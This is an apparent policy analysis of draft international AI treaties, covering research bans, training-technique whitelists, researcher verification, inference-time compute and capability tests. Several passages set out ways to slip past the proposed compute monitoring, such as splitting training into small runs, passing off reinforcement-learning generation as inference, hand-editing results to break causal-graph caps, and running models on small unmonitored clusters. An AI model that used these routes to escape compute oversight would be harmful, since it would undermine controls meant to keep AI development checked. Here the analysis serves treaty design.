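A treaty would have to keep lowering its cap as long as algorithms kept improving, so the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they don't think a cap can last without it.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the agreement. It lists four kinds:

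- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed
- distributed or decentralised training methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds"
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
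- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The clauses on chip research help keep inspections effective. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also allow production outside the few factories that inspectors would watch.

The article allows work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, if that work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

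A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body classifies restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and the division can review it. The draft gives no test for telling the two classes apart and doesn't specify which of the four kinds of research are prohibited at the start. Read strictly, the ban covers no research until the division makes its first decisions, although Article I would still forbid work that materially advances towards superintelligence.

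The wording can be circumvented in much the same way as the definition of a training run. A method that cuts training compute by 20% is hardly dramatic, but ten such methods together cut it by 89%, a ninefold gain in efficiency, and ten separate laboratories could each publish one. The division could judge whole lines of research instead of single papers, but the article doesn't require this.

The phrase "specifically optimized to evade" makes legality depend on why someone designed a method. One engineer might develop a way to join separately trained models because it saves money on network cables, while another develops the same method to keep each training run below 10^22 FLOP. Only the second engineer clearly breaks the rule, and only if inspectors can prove the motive. The neighbouring clause on distributed training is better drafted because it depends on what a method "would enable",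 and negotiators could use that wording in both clauses.

The exemption for applications has a harder problem, because research on a specific application can turn out to advance AI in general. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper on machine translation. Article VIII would have exempted their work unless a reviewer had foreseen that it would become the basis of nearly all general-purpose language models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

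The Miotti–Wasil draft has no comparable ban. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either reduces the compute, data, time or money needed to develop advanced AI or makes AI more capable, but no operative article uses the term. The article on revising thresholds mentions "algorithmic progress", but only as a reason to review the cap each year. The definition may be left over from a clause that Miotti and Wasil dropped. Under this draft, a laboratory could openly work on making the 10^24 FLOP cap obsolete.

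### The technique whitelist

In case the ban fails to prevent a discovery, the MIRI draft also restricts training runs above the monitored threshold to a whitelist of techniques. Inspectors check the training code against the whitelist before a run starts.

A secret team might find a much better training method using a few unmonitored chips. To benefit fully, it would need a large cluster, and most of those would be monitored. On a monitored cluster, the team would have to show inspectors code containing a method that isn't on the list, which Scher and colleagues would treat as evidence of restricted research. Scher considers this code review one of the most valuable checks available, though it can't stop a state from using the method in a secret data centre.

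The whitelist also works better than the cap when governments disagree. If the United States and China cannot agree on changes, the cap stays too high, but a new technique stays off the whitelist, so developers cannot use it in large training runs.

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may use any technique. A method that made training ten times as efficient would let an unreported run match an ordinary run of 10^23 FLOP. A method would have to make training a hundred times as efficient for one unreported run to match a whitelisted run at the cap. But a developer could also split the work across many runs. The hundred small post-training runs discussed earlier, which total 9 × 10^23 FLOP, would match 9 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training if they used the tenfold method.

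Article VIII forbids conducting or sharing prohibited research, but it doesn't expressly forbid training a model with the results. A company in a member state might therefore be acting legally if it took a method from a paper published in a country outside the agreement and used it in small training runs. The draft could close this gap by banning the use of prohibited methods at any scale, though inspectors would rarely see the smallest runs.

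Nobody has written the list, and its effect would depend heavily on how detailed it is. An entry such as "gradient-based optimisation" would allow almost any new variant. If each entry specified exact formulas, developers would need permission for trivial changes. The draft lets the Technical Body approve small modifications in advance, but only for a particular run.

### The argument for restricting research

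The case for Article VIII rests on four claims, of which the drafters state the first three more or less directly:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and algorithms.
2. A cap limits only the compute.
3. If algorithms keep improving, models trained under the cap will eventually be dangerous.
4. A ban can slow the improvement enough to matter.

There is good evidence that capability depends on compute and algorithms. Scher also counts data as a separate input and thinks a lasting halt must restrict it too. Article VIII restricts better "methods" of training, which probably includes a new way to filter web pages but less clearly includes paying ten thousand engineers to write model solutions. Inspectors would see the resulting data in a monitored run but would struggle to say what made it an improvement. Scher suggests limiting how much of the data AI models may generate, which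 models may generate it, or which subjects it may cover.

A compute cap can also limit research, because researchers need compute for experiments. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP allows nearly all the experiments behind past inventions, so it is roughly accurate to say that the cap limits only compute.

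Whether better algorithms would eventually make the cap ineffective depends on how much algorithms can still improve. Scher and colleagues point out that current models need far more data than people do. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while a person may hear and read a few hundred million words by adulthood. The comparison suggests much better algorithms are possible, but evolution also shaped the brain, and nobody knows whether engineers can match it with little compute.

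The need for a research ban also depends on how long the treaty has to last. If efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold safety margin lasts about four years, so a treaty meant to last three years could do without a ban. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so their argument for a ban holds unless efficiency progress stalls by itself.

The last claim has the least support. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a tenth of the effort would stretch the four-year margin to about 42 years. But researchers duplicate each other's work, so a tenth of them might make much more than a tenth of the discoveries. If progress followed the square root of effort, the margin would last about 13 years, or about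 six if algorithms had been improving tenfold a year before the ban. That would still be a large gain, but far less than halting progress for decades.

### Checking what researchers do

Article IX requires each country to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in fields close to the banned research, punishes violations and takes reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers while the researcher's own government observes to prevent misconduct. The officials may also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside organisations whose legal work resembles restricted research. Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them and their families asylum, and voids any contract that would silence them.

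These checks are practical only if there are few enough people to watch. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The wider circles are much bigger:

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
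| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

A team that interviewed one person each working day could see about 220 people a year. Two large governments could easily afford the roughly 320 teams needed to interview every conference attendee annually, but interviewing ten million people a year would take 45,000 teams. The checks therefore work if important discoveries come from known experts, but much less well if they come from a talented student.

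Scher, one of the draft's four authors, lists 28 verification measures, though five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to introduce, but a capable violator could easily arrange false statements. Full-time auditors have a precedent in the resident government inspectors that American nuclear plants have had since 1978. Automated review of a company's code would intrude less on trade secrets, but both sides would have to trust the reviewing AI. Lie detector results would be useful mainly as a reason to investigate further.

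The ranking is an informal judgement, and Scher tested none of the measures. One proposal is to test models for capability gains that nobody can explain by permitted means. This depends on good tests, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Scher and colleagues consider a secret data centre the hardest case, because a state could use it both to test ideas and to run AI models that think up new ones and write the code for experiments. Small teams are almost as difficult, since around half of the inventions in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher and colleagues know of no way to find every cluster of that size. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could develop an alternative to today's neural networks. They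 expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but don't say the same of small ones. The whitelist does little against methods that need hardly any compute, but it helps with those that still need a lot, because a small team has to gain access to a large cluster before its discovery matters much.

Challenge inspections also have a political weakness, because the Executive Council must approve them by consensus. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although, as Scher notes, no state has yet used the procedure.

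### Secrecy laws and free speech

Article VIII forbids parties to share prohibited research by "teaching" or "publishing", a ban that would be difficult to enforce in the United States. The First Amendment protects scientific speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that block publication in advance. Signing a treaty would not change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. If a court struck down the publishing ban, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, since a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for not complying.

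Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under its "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

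The drafters also cite the export rules that treated cryptography as a military item until 1996, but that precedent is discouraging. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged the rules in court and won. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

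A training method is more like cryptography than a bomb, because someone can describe it in a few pages and test it on a computer. Knowing how a hydrogen bomb works is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips similarly limit what someone can do with a training method, as long as dangerous models need many of them, so secrecy about algorithms is most useful while chip controls hold. Scher and colleagues claim that precedents show such measures are possible, but not that they will work.

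American law gives the government more room to regulate experiments than publications. Training a model is conduct, and the government could restrict which techniques a large cluster may run without stopping anyone from writing about them. It can also decide what research it pays for. The drafters suggest that countries start with publication and funding, but the United States would do better to start with experiments and funding. Leaving publication unrestricted would weaken the ban, since a published paper could help a secret project anywhere.

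Unclear limits on the ban make the free-speech problem worse, because researchers who cannot tell what is illegal will avoid legal work too. The draft would create an office to answer questions about the rules, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for American nuclear secrets. Scher would add advance registration of research plans near the limits, so that researchers could get a ruling before they started. Automated review might keep this fast. But an official who wrongly approves a dangerous project faces far more blame than one who wrongly refuses a harmless one, so the ban would probably cover more research over time.

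### What a ban would cost

Most efficiency research has nothing to do with evading a treaty. It makes AI cheaper, reduces data centres' electricity use, and lets universities do work that only large companies could afford before. The ban would stop much of this research, along with the development of better AI chips. It would also do some harm to other industries, because the article also covers advances in chip components, and manufacturers use many of the same processes for phones and AI processors.

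Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up useful capabilities. They expect the ban to be fairly broad within AI but hope it will do negligible damage elsewhere. People could keep using existing models, and the Technical Body could exempt medical, self-driving and safety projects from the training limits, but these allowances wouldn't replace discoveries that a more capable general model might have made. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to be catastrophic.

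A government could also misuse the system for tracking researchers by refusing permits to its critics or reading their files. The drafters reply that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence could concentrate power far more. Anyone who shares that forecast has a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but the forecast doesn't make abuse less likely. Scher warns that several of the measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

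### When AI does the research

Interviews, employment records and whistleblowers will reveal less as AI models take over the research, because these methods uncover only what people know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

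The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude examine how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The 26% is therefore a company's estimate based on ratings by its own product. It also doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, since leading many routine tasks may contribute less than one good idea.

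METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, AI still mostly helps human researchers and cannot yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

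Even this level of help undermines the checks on people. If each member of a secret project had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of 100 would have an 87% chance of being exposed that year, while a team of five that left most of the work to AI would have a 10% chance. The smaller team would also hire fewer known experts, so tracking experts' jobs would reveal less. The drafters' list of people to watch is short only because the necessary skills are rare, and in time the model might supply those skills itself, leaving the project with no need for experts.

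In declared facilities, AI-led research may be easier to check than human research, because software can log and search everything a model writes, while inspectors cannot read a scientist's thoughts. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Anthropic already uses similar monitoring for safety. According to IT之家, Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for closer examination and passes roughly 50 to human reviewers. Adding a search for forbidden research would be a modest change, but it would be much harder to prove to a rival government that the search covered every chip.

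The whitelist also keeps its value, because inspectors compare the training code with the list whether a person or a model wrote it.

Neither measure covers unmonitored chips. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form and fit comfortably in the memory of 16 H100s, so an owner could run a model of that size without declaring anything. If a future model of similar size could do AI research well, a small unmonitored cluster could run both the model and its small experiments.

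Scher and colleagues say that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training. They discuss restricting chips to an approved list of models, or keeping new models from learning to do research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data. The limit on code would not affect models that already exist. An approved list could exclude those models from monitored chips, but the current draft lets people keep using them, and anyone who has downloaded one could still run it on unmonitored chips.

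## Computation spent after training

Anyone who can run an existing model can improve its output by letting it compute for longer, which developers call inference-time scaling. A cap on training compute does not cover this computation. The technique was minor when Miotti and Wasil wrote their draft in 2023, but it is now a normal way to use the strongest models.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

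The simplest way to use more computation after training is to let a model reason for longer. This gives it a chance to notice mistakes or try another approach. The s1 model gained the last seven percentage points of its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition this way.

A developer can also have the model make many attempts and keep one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. Someone still has to find the correct attempt, which is easy when a computer can check it, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass tests. Otherwise developers often take the most common answer. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained only by reinforcement learning. It scored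 71.0% on AIME 2024 with single attempts and 86.7% with the most common of 64 answers. Choosing the most common answer fails when the model's usual answer is wrong, and extra attempts don't help if p is zero.

Models can use tools for tasks they do badly on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model solved 92.7% of the AIME 2025 problems without tools and 99.5% when it could run Python programs.

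Models can also work in teams. In June 2025 Anthropic described a system in which a lead model divides a research question among several helper models. The system scored 90% higher on an internal test than the lead model alone, and used roughly four times as many tokens as a single agent typically does.

### Replacing training with inference

Pistillo and Villalobos express the benefit of extra inference as a reduction in training compute, based on estimates Epoch AI published in 2023. With the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train and 2N FLOP to generate one token. A training run of 10^24 FLOP therefore produces a model with about 9 × 10^10 parameters, which needs about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

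Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on each request can make a model perform about as well as one trained with 100 times more compute. The gains then level off on most tasks but continue in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. These estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train to make good use of extra inference, so the same amount of extra inference may now replace more training.

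This is usually inefficient for a popular service, because every answer takes more computation. It suits someone with a few hard questions much better. If a state wanted 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and spent 1,000 times the normal amount of computation on every one, it would use 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP in total. That is less than a fifth of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use for training without a report. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take less computation only after about half a billion such questions.

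### The Navier–Stokes result

In September 2026 OpenAI used a very large amount of inference to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous agents found the solution using a model that the public can't access. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents took about 88 hours, sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning the argument into a proof that a computer could check.

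The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems OpenAI attempted, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A training run at the MIRI draft's cap cost about a million dollars in 2025, so a rich developer who had reached the cap would have plenty of money left for inference.

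The result doesn't show that a model trained under the cap could have done the same. Axios quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and OpenAI says it launched the effort partly because of a step change in the model's performance. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, but training GPT-4 in 2022 already took about twenty times as much as the treaty caps allow. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the chance p of finding a crucial step might have been zero, and 10,000 copies would then have been no better than one. We also can't tell from a single success how much was due to the large team and how much to the stronger model. Mathematics is unusually favourable to this approach because a proof checker can reject wrong answers with almost no computation.

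### What the MIRI draft permits

None of the MIRI draft's compute thresholds applies to inference. A declared data centre could use 10^26 FLOP to run DeepSeek-V3 on a single question. Article II's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" also excludes methods that don't change the parameters, "such as prompting". Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents are all excluded if they use an unmodified model.

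The draft is less clear about research into better ways of running models. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the research ban would have to cover advances in inference algorithms. But the relevant category in Article VIII mentions only "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". A government that wanted to restrict the research could point out that the article's list begins with "includes", and that the Research Controls division may extend it. Adding "or running" after "training" would be simpler, with an exemption for people who are just writing prompts.

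Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into training compute and adding it to the model's total. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP and run with 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap. (In their own example, they describe an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.) They concede that regulators would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP. Under a ban, a model's legality would also depend on how its users run it, so a model that was legal when released could become illegal if a user asked it the same question a thousand times.

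### Telling inference from training

Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body restrict how monitored chips operate, so that they can run models but not train them. It mentions limits on the links between chips, arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory).

Limiting the bandwidth of links works because inference only has to send out text, while training across many machines requires exchanging far more data. Two servers that together write 30,000 tokens a second need about one megabit per second to send their text, a hundredth of the bandwidth of a home connection. Training methods that need less communication have already narrowed the gap, and Scher and colleagues base their claim about bandwidth on "the algorithms of 2025".

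Inspectors could also limit a chip's arithmetic speed, which would slow training but not light use of a trained model. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory but does only two operations with each. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so this work uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Holding the chip to a tenth of its arithmetic speed would make training roughly ten times slower, without slowing a chip that serves up to about 30 users at once. Commercial services would have to buy extra chips, because they handle many more users per chip and also have to read long documents, which takes much more arithmetic.

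Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on links, four include remote kill switches and two include limits on arithmetic speed or precision. The last count should arguably be three, because *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay behind the Aguirre proposal (Aguirre, 2025), also describes a speed limit that the hardware could enforce.

Reinforcement learning makes all these limits less reliable, because much of it is inference. The model generates many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer then adjusts the parameters. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so if the developer trains on one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations. Generation can also run on distant machines connected by slow links. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2,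 a 32-billion-parameter model, on attempts generated on volunteers' machines around the world.

Suppose a model of that size writes 450 billion tokens of attempts in a monitored data centre restricted to inference, using 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer then trains the model elsewhere on the best 45 billion tokens, which takes 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about six days on 16 unmonitored H100s. The total is 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer should report it under the draft's definition of a training run, which explicitly includes reinforcement learning. But the developer could argue that the attempts count as ordinary inference, which would leave the training below the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP. A company that stores a teacher model's answers before training a student model on them could make the same argument.

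Inspectors in the data centre would see only a model writing text. Their best clue would be the new parameters the developer has to keep bringing back later, because reinforcement learning works better if the attempts come from the latest version of the model. The draft could require every monitored facility to register a digital fingerprint of each model it runs. A changed fingerprint would show that someone had trained the model, and the developer would have to explain where. Companies can legally make small changes to their models, so there would be many new fingerprints, but registering one takes seconds.

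If the Technical Body can't verify what chips are doing, Article VII requires their owners to switch them off. Barnett points out that this would destroy the economic benefits of running existing models, which are one of the draft's main attractions for governments.

### A cap on operations per second

The Aguirre proposal restricts inference directly through its cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed. A model with 10^11 active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the cap allows 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, enough to run ten million copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

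The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 per agent. If their model had 10^11 active parameters, they used less than 0.1% of the cap. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, and this estimate leaves out the computation for reading. Even if the model had ten times as many parameters and reading raised the total computation another tenfold, the agents would have used only about 8% of the cap. A cap this high would hardly affect even very large research projects, and makes sense only as a barrier to runaway superintelligence.

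The proposal also limits the total computation used to produce any single output to 10^27 FLOP, including the training of the model. A developer therefore can't stop training at the cap and make up the difference with unlimited inference, as it could under either treaty text. A system running at the maximum speed on one continuous task would reach this limit in less than four months.

The compute causal graph determines whether 10,000 parallel agents count as one system. The same rule adds a teacher model's training computation to its student's. A system's speed is the computation that went into its next output, divided by the time since its previous output. If one agent's message could change what another writes, both agents' computation counts.

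| Arrangement | Counted together? |
|---|---|
| 10,000 agents that exchange messages | Yes |
| 1,000 separate attempts, from which a program picks the best | Yes, because a different result in any attempt could change the choice |
| 1,000 separate attempts, from which a person picks the best | Probably, since the exception for discarded trials mentions only trained models |
| Two teams of agents, with a person rewriting the results that pass between them | Probably not, because the graph stops at a significant human change |
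| A chat service with millions of unrelated users | No by the definition, but yes by the suggested approximation |

Rewriting results by hand is an obvious way to get round the cap. Ten teams could each run at the maximum speed while staff exchanged edited summaries every evening. This would slow the work, but many research projects already move at about that pace.

The proposal suggests approximating a model's speed by the speed of the whole cluster that runs it. This creates a problem for regulators, because it could restrict a large chat service whose users have nothing to do with each other. At 5 × 10^8 tokens a second, a service would write about 1.3 × 10^15 tokens a month. Google said in October 2025 that its products together processed about that many, although the figure included input text and much of the work probably went to smaller models. A company of that size might have to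 divide its service among several clusters.

Aguirre would enforce such limits partly through the chips. The remote governor that licenses large clusters could also license inference for short periods, so that withholding the next licence would turn off a model. Each chip could also carry a list of the chips it may connect to, which would limit how many could work together. This list would not stop agents from exchanging text through ordinary servers.

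### Whether existing models are still safe to run

Scher and colleagues accept unrestricted inference only until a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI development. They judged that the models of August 2025 didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone.

That judgement can no longer be relied on for the strongest models of late 2026. The Anthropic and METR estimates suggest that models already speed up AI research, and results from OpenAI's internal model show that a team of agents can do original research at the highest level, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models plausibly meet Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model, which includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one.

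The speed-up at Anthropic might not be repeated under a treaty. It came from models working with skilled staff and an enormous supply of chips for experiments, and a treaty would take away most of the chips. AI research also has no equivalent of a proof checker, since a promising method may fail at a larger scale. But the draft is meant to stop AI development well before the danger point, and by that standard a plausible case is enough to require controls.

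The draft's permission to run existing models would cover a company's most capable internal model as well as DeepSeek-V3. Negotiators could set an earlier cutoff date and allow unrestricted inference only on models that the public could already download by then, which nobody can recall anyway. Newer models would need approval, perhaps after capability tests.

Barnett describes two ways of controlling inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or they could check that chips run only approved models. Under either approach, they would have to monitor even small clusters if those clusters could run a dangerous model. Lowering the cluster limit from 16 H100s to 8 would leave unmonitored owners with at most 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little to run DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit form. But the model needs only about 335 gigabytes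 in 4-bit form, so the limit would have to fall to four H100s.

Barnett also suggests that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which inspectors already monitor, but a small cluster could generate as many tokens over a longer time. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second when running V3 and R1 as part of a large service. At that speed, two unmonitored servers would take about seven weeks to generate the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated in 88 hours. Two servers outside such a service would be slower, and V3 is a much weaker model. Still, the job would take months rather than decades.

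### Arguments for and against inference caps

Developers who can't train larger models have a reason to spend the money on running the ones they have, and they will put more effort into doing that well. An inference cap would limit this shift. A cap on speed would also limit how many copies of a capable model could work together on a better successor, which could give governments more time to react if an intelligence explosion began. Operations are also much easier to count than dangerous ideas are to detect. According to the Aguirre proposal, inspectors could rely on usage figures from the chips without seeing any data or models.

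The main objection to a cap on this computation is that no single number is low enough to stop dangerous work and high enough for ordinary business. A cap might have had to be around 10^17 FLOP/s, or about a hundred H100s, to prevent the Navier–Stokes project. A hospital group or a large software company could need more than that at busy times. Dangerous and ordinary uses differ in what the model is doing, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

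Inspectors would therefore have to read some of the traffic or scan it with software. Companies already do this to catch people who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know whether such monitoring is comprehensive or would stay reliable as models improve. Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles. If a service handles a billion requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, reviewers would have 100,000 innocent requests to read every day, and under a treaty those reviewers might work for a foreign government.

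A cap could also discourage safety checks. Many developers have a second model examine what the first one writes. If the second model can block an answer, its computation is part of the causal graph and counts toward the cap. A treaty should exempt such checks, although developers would then have a reason to describe other computation as checking.

Limiting the use of particular models would be more practical. People could run DeepSeek-V3 as much as they liked, while a company with a model that could do AI research would need a licence for each large team of agents. Inspectors would read far fewer conversations, and most users would notice nothing. But this works only while the developer holds every copy of the model, so the treaty would also have to bar the company from publishing the parameters and require it to protect them from theft.

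## Limits on capability as a backstop

Before anyone can license only the models that can do AI research, somebody has to establish which models those are. A capability backstop is a clause that depends on what a model can do, whatever compute went into it. In principle it covers models that distillation, better algorithms or split runs have kept under the cap. The drafts contain three forms of it:

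- a ban on a result, such as human-level AI or superintelligence
- a test that can pause training
- a test whose results can change the compute limits.

### Bans on a result

Article II, paragraph 4 of the Miotti–Wasil draft would require states to prohibit "the development and use" of human-level AI, artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" AI. A company that developed such a system would violate this prohibition whether it used 10^20 or 10^27 FLOP.

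It is hard to tell which systems the draft bans. It treats human-level AI and artificial general intelligence as the same thing, AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but doesn't say which people the AI must match or how many tasks count as a wide variety. GPT-4 had already passed a simulated bar exam when the draft came out in 2023, so a strict reader could have considered it banned. A lenient reader could still exempt the models of late 2026 because they rely on people for the most important parts of AI research.

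Paragraph 4 also covers fewer activities than the compute cap does. Paragraph 1 forbids the transfer and possession of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, whereas paragraph 4 mentions only development and use. Under a literal reading, a state could keep or sell a human-level model trained below the cap as long as nobody ran it. Negotiators could fix this by copying paragraph 1's list of prohibited activities into paragraph 4.

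Article I of the MIRI draft bans superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition matches the danger they fear, but nobody can test for it directly. A system could pass such a test only by destroying humanity, and a failure would be weak evidence that it lacked the capability, since it might have held back or needed better tools.

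Article I therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, so a state can object before it exists. The article doesn't specify which abilities would show such an advance. An annex could list abilities that inspectors can test safely, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help or carrying an AI research project from idea to result.

The Aguirre proposal classifies systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, rather than by a single definition. A system strong in only one, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, needs no permission for training. A developer must register a system strong in two, and needs independent audits and an approved safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, a government must approve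 a safety and security plan before training begins. The caps on compute apply in addition to these rules.

Aguirre's essay classes GPT-4 as general but not autonomous, and not expert enough to count as intelligent. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3 is both general and intelligent, and software that lets it use tools over many steps can make it autonomous. The proposal covers this case by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. But the developer has to apply for approval before training, when it can only predict which properties the model will have.

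### Tests that pause a run or change the limits

Under Article IV, paragraph 2(e) of the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body can pause a monitored run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This vague wording is useful against dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but it gives a developer plenty of room to dispute an order. The body can also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

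The voting rules are a bigger weakness. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run before it starts, but once it is under way, either government can veto the Technical Body's order to pause it. This makes a run harder to stop after it starts, when inspectors have more evidence about it. A better rule would keep a pause in force until both governments agreed to lift it.

There is also little time for testing. At the speed the drafters assume, 1,000 H100s reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, while a careful trial with human participants can take months. The draft could require a run to pause at fixed points, such as 1.25, 2.5 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, until testers have finished. But a pre-training checkpoint can look much weaker than the finished model, because reinforcement learning comes later.

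Article XIII lets the Technical Body require tests of finished models from declared training runs and use the results to judge whether the limits on training, chip clusters and research need to change. A bad result can therefore lead to a lower cap for the next model, but the review doesn't by itself stop anyone from using the model that failed. Article I would stop its use only if the model were a superintelligence.

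Developers have to declare only training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so these tests miss many of the models made by circumventing the cap. Examples include an old model changed by a hundred small fine-tuning runs and a small model distilled from a strong one. The reviews also miss models that predate the agreement, including a company's best internal model, unless somebody trains them further in a declared run.

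The Miotti–Wasil draft requires safeguards at 10^21 FLOP and above, a tenth of the MIRI figure, and its examples of safeguards include predictions of dangerous capabilities. But each state chooses its own safeguards, and no article specifies the capability score at which a project should stop.

| Clause | Trigger | Does it reach runs below 10^22 FLOP? | Can it act before training ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
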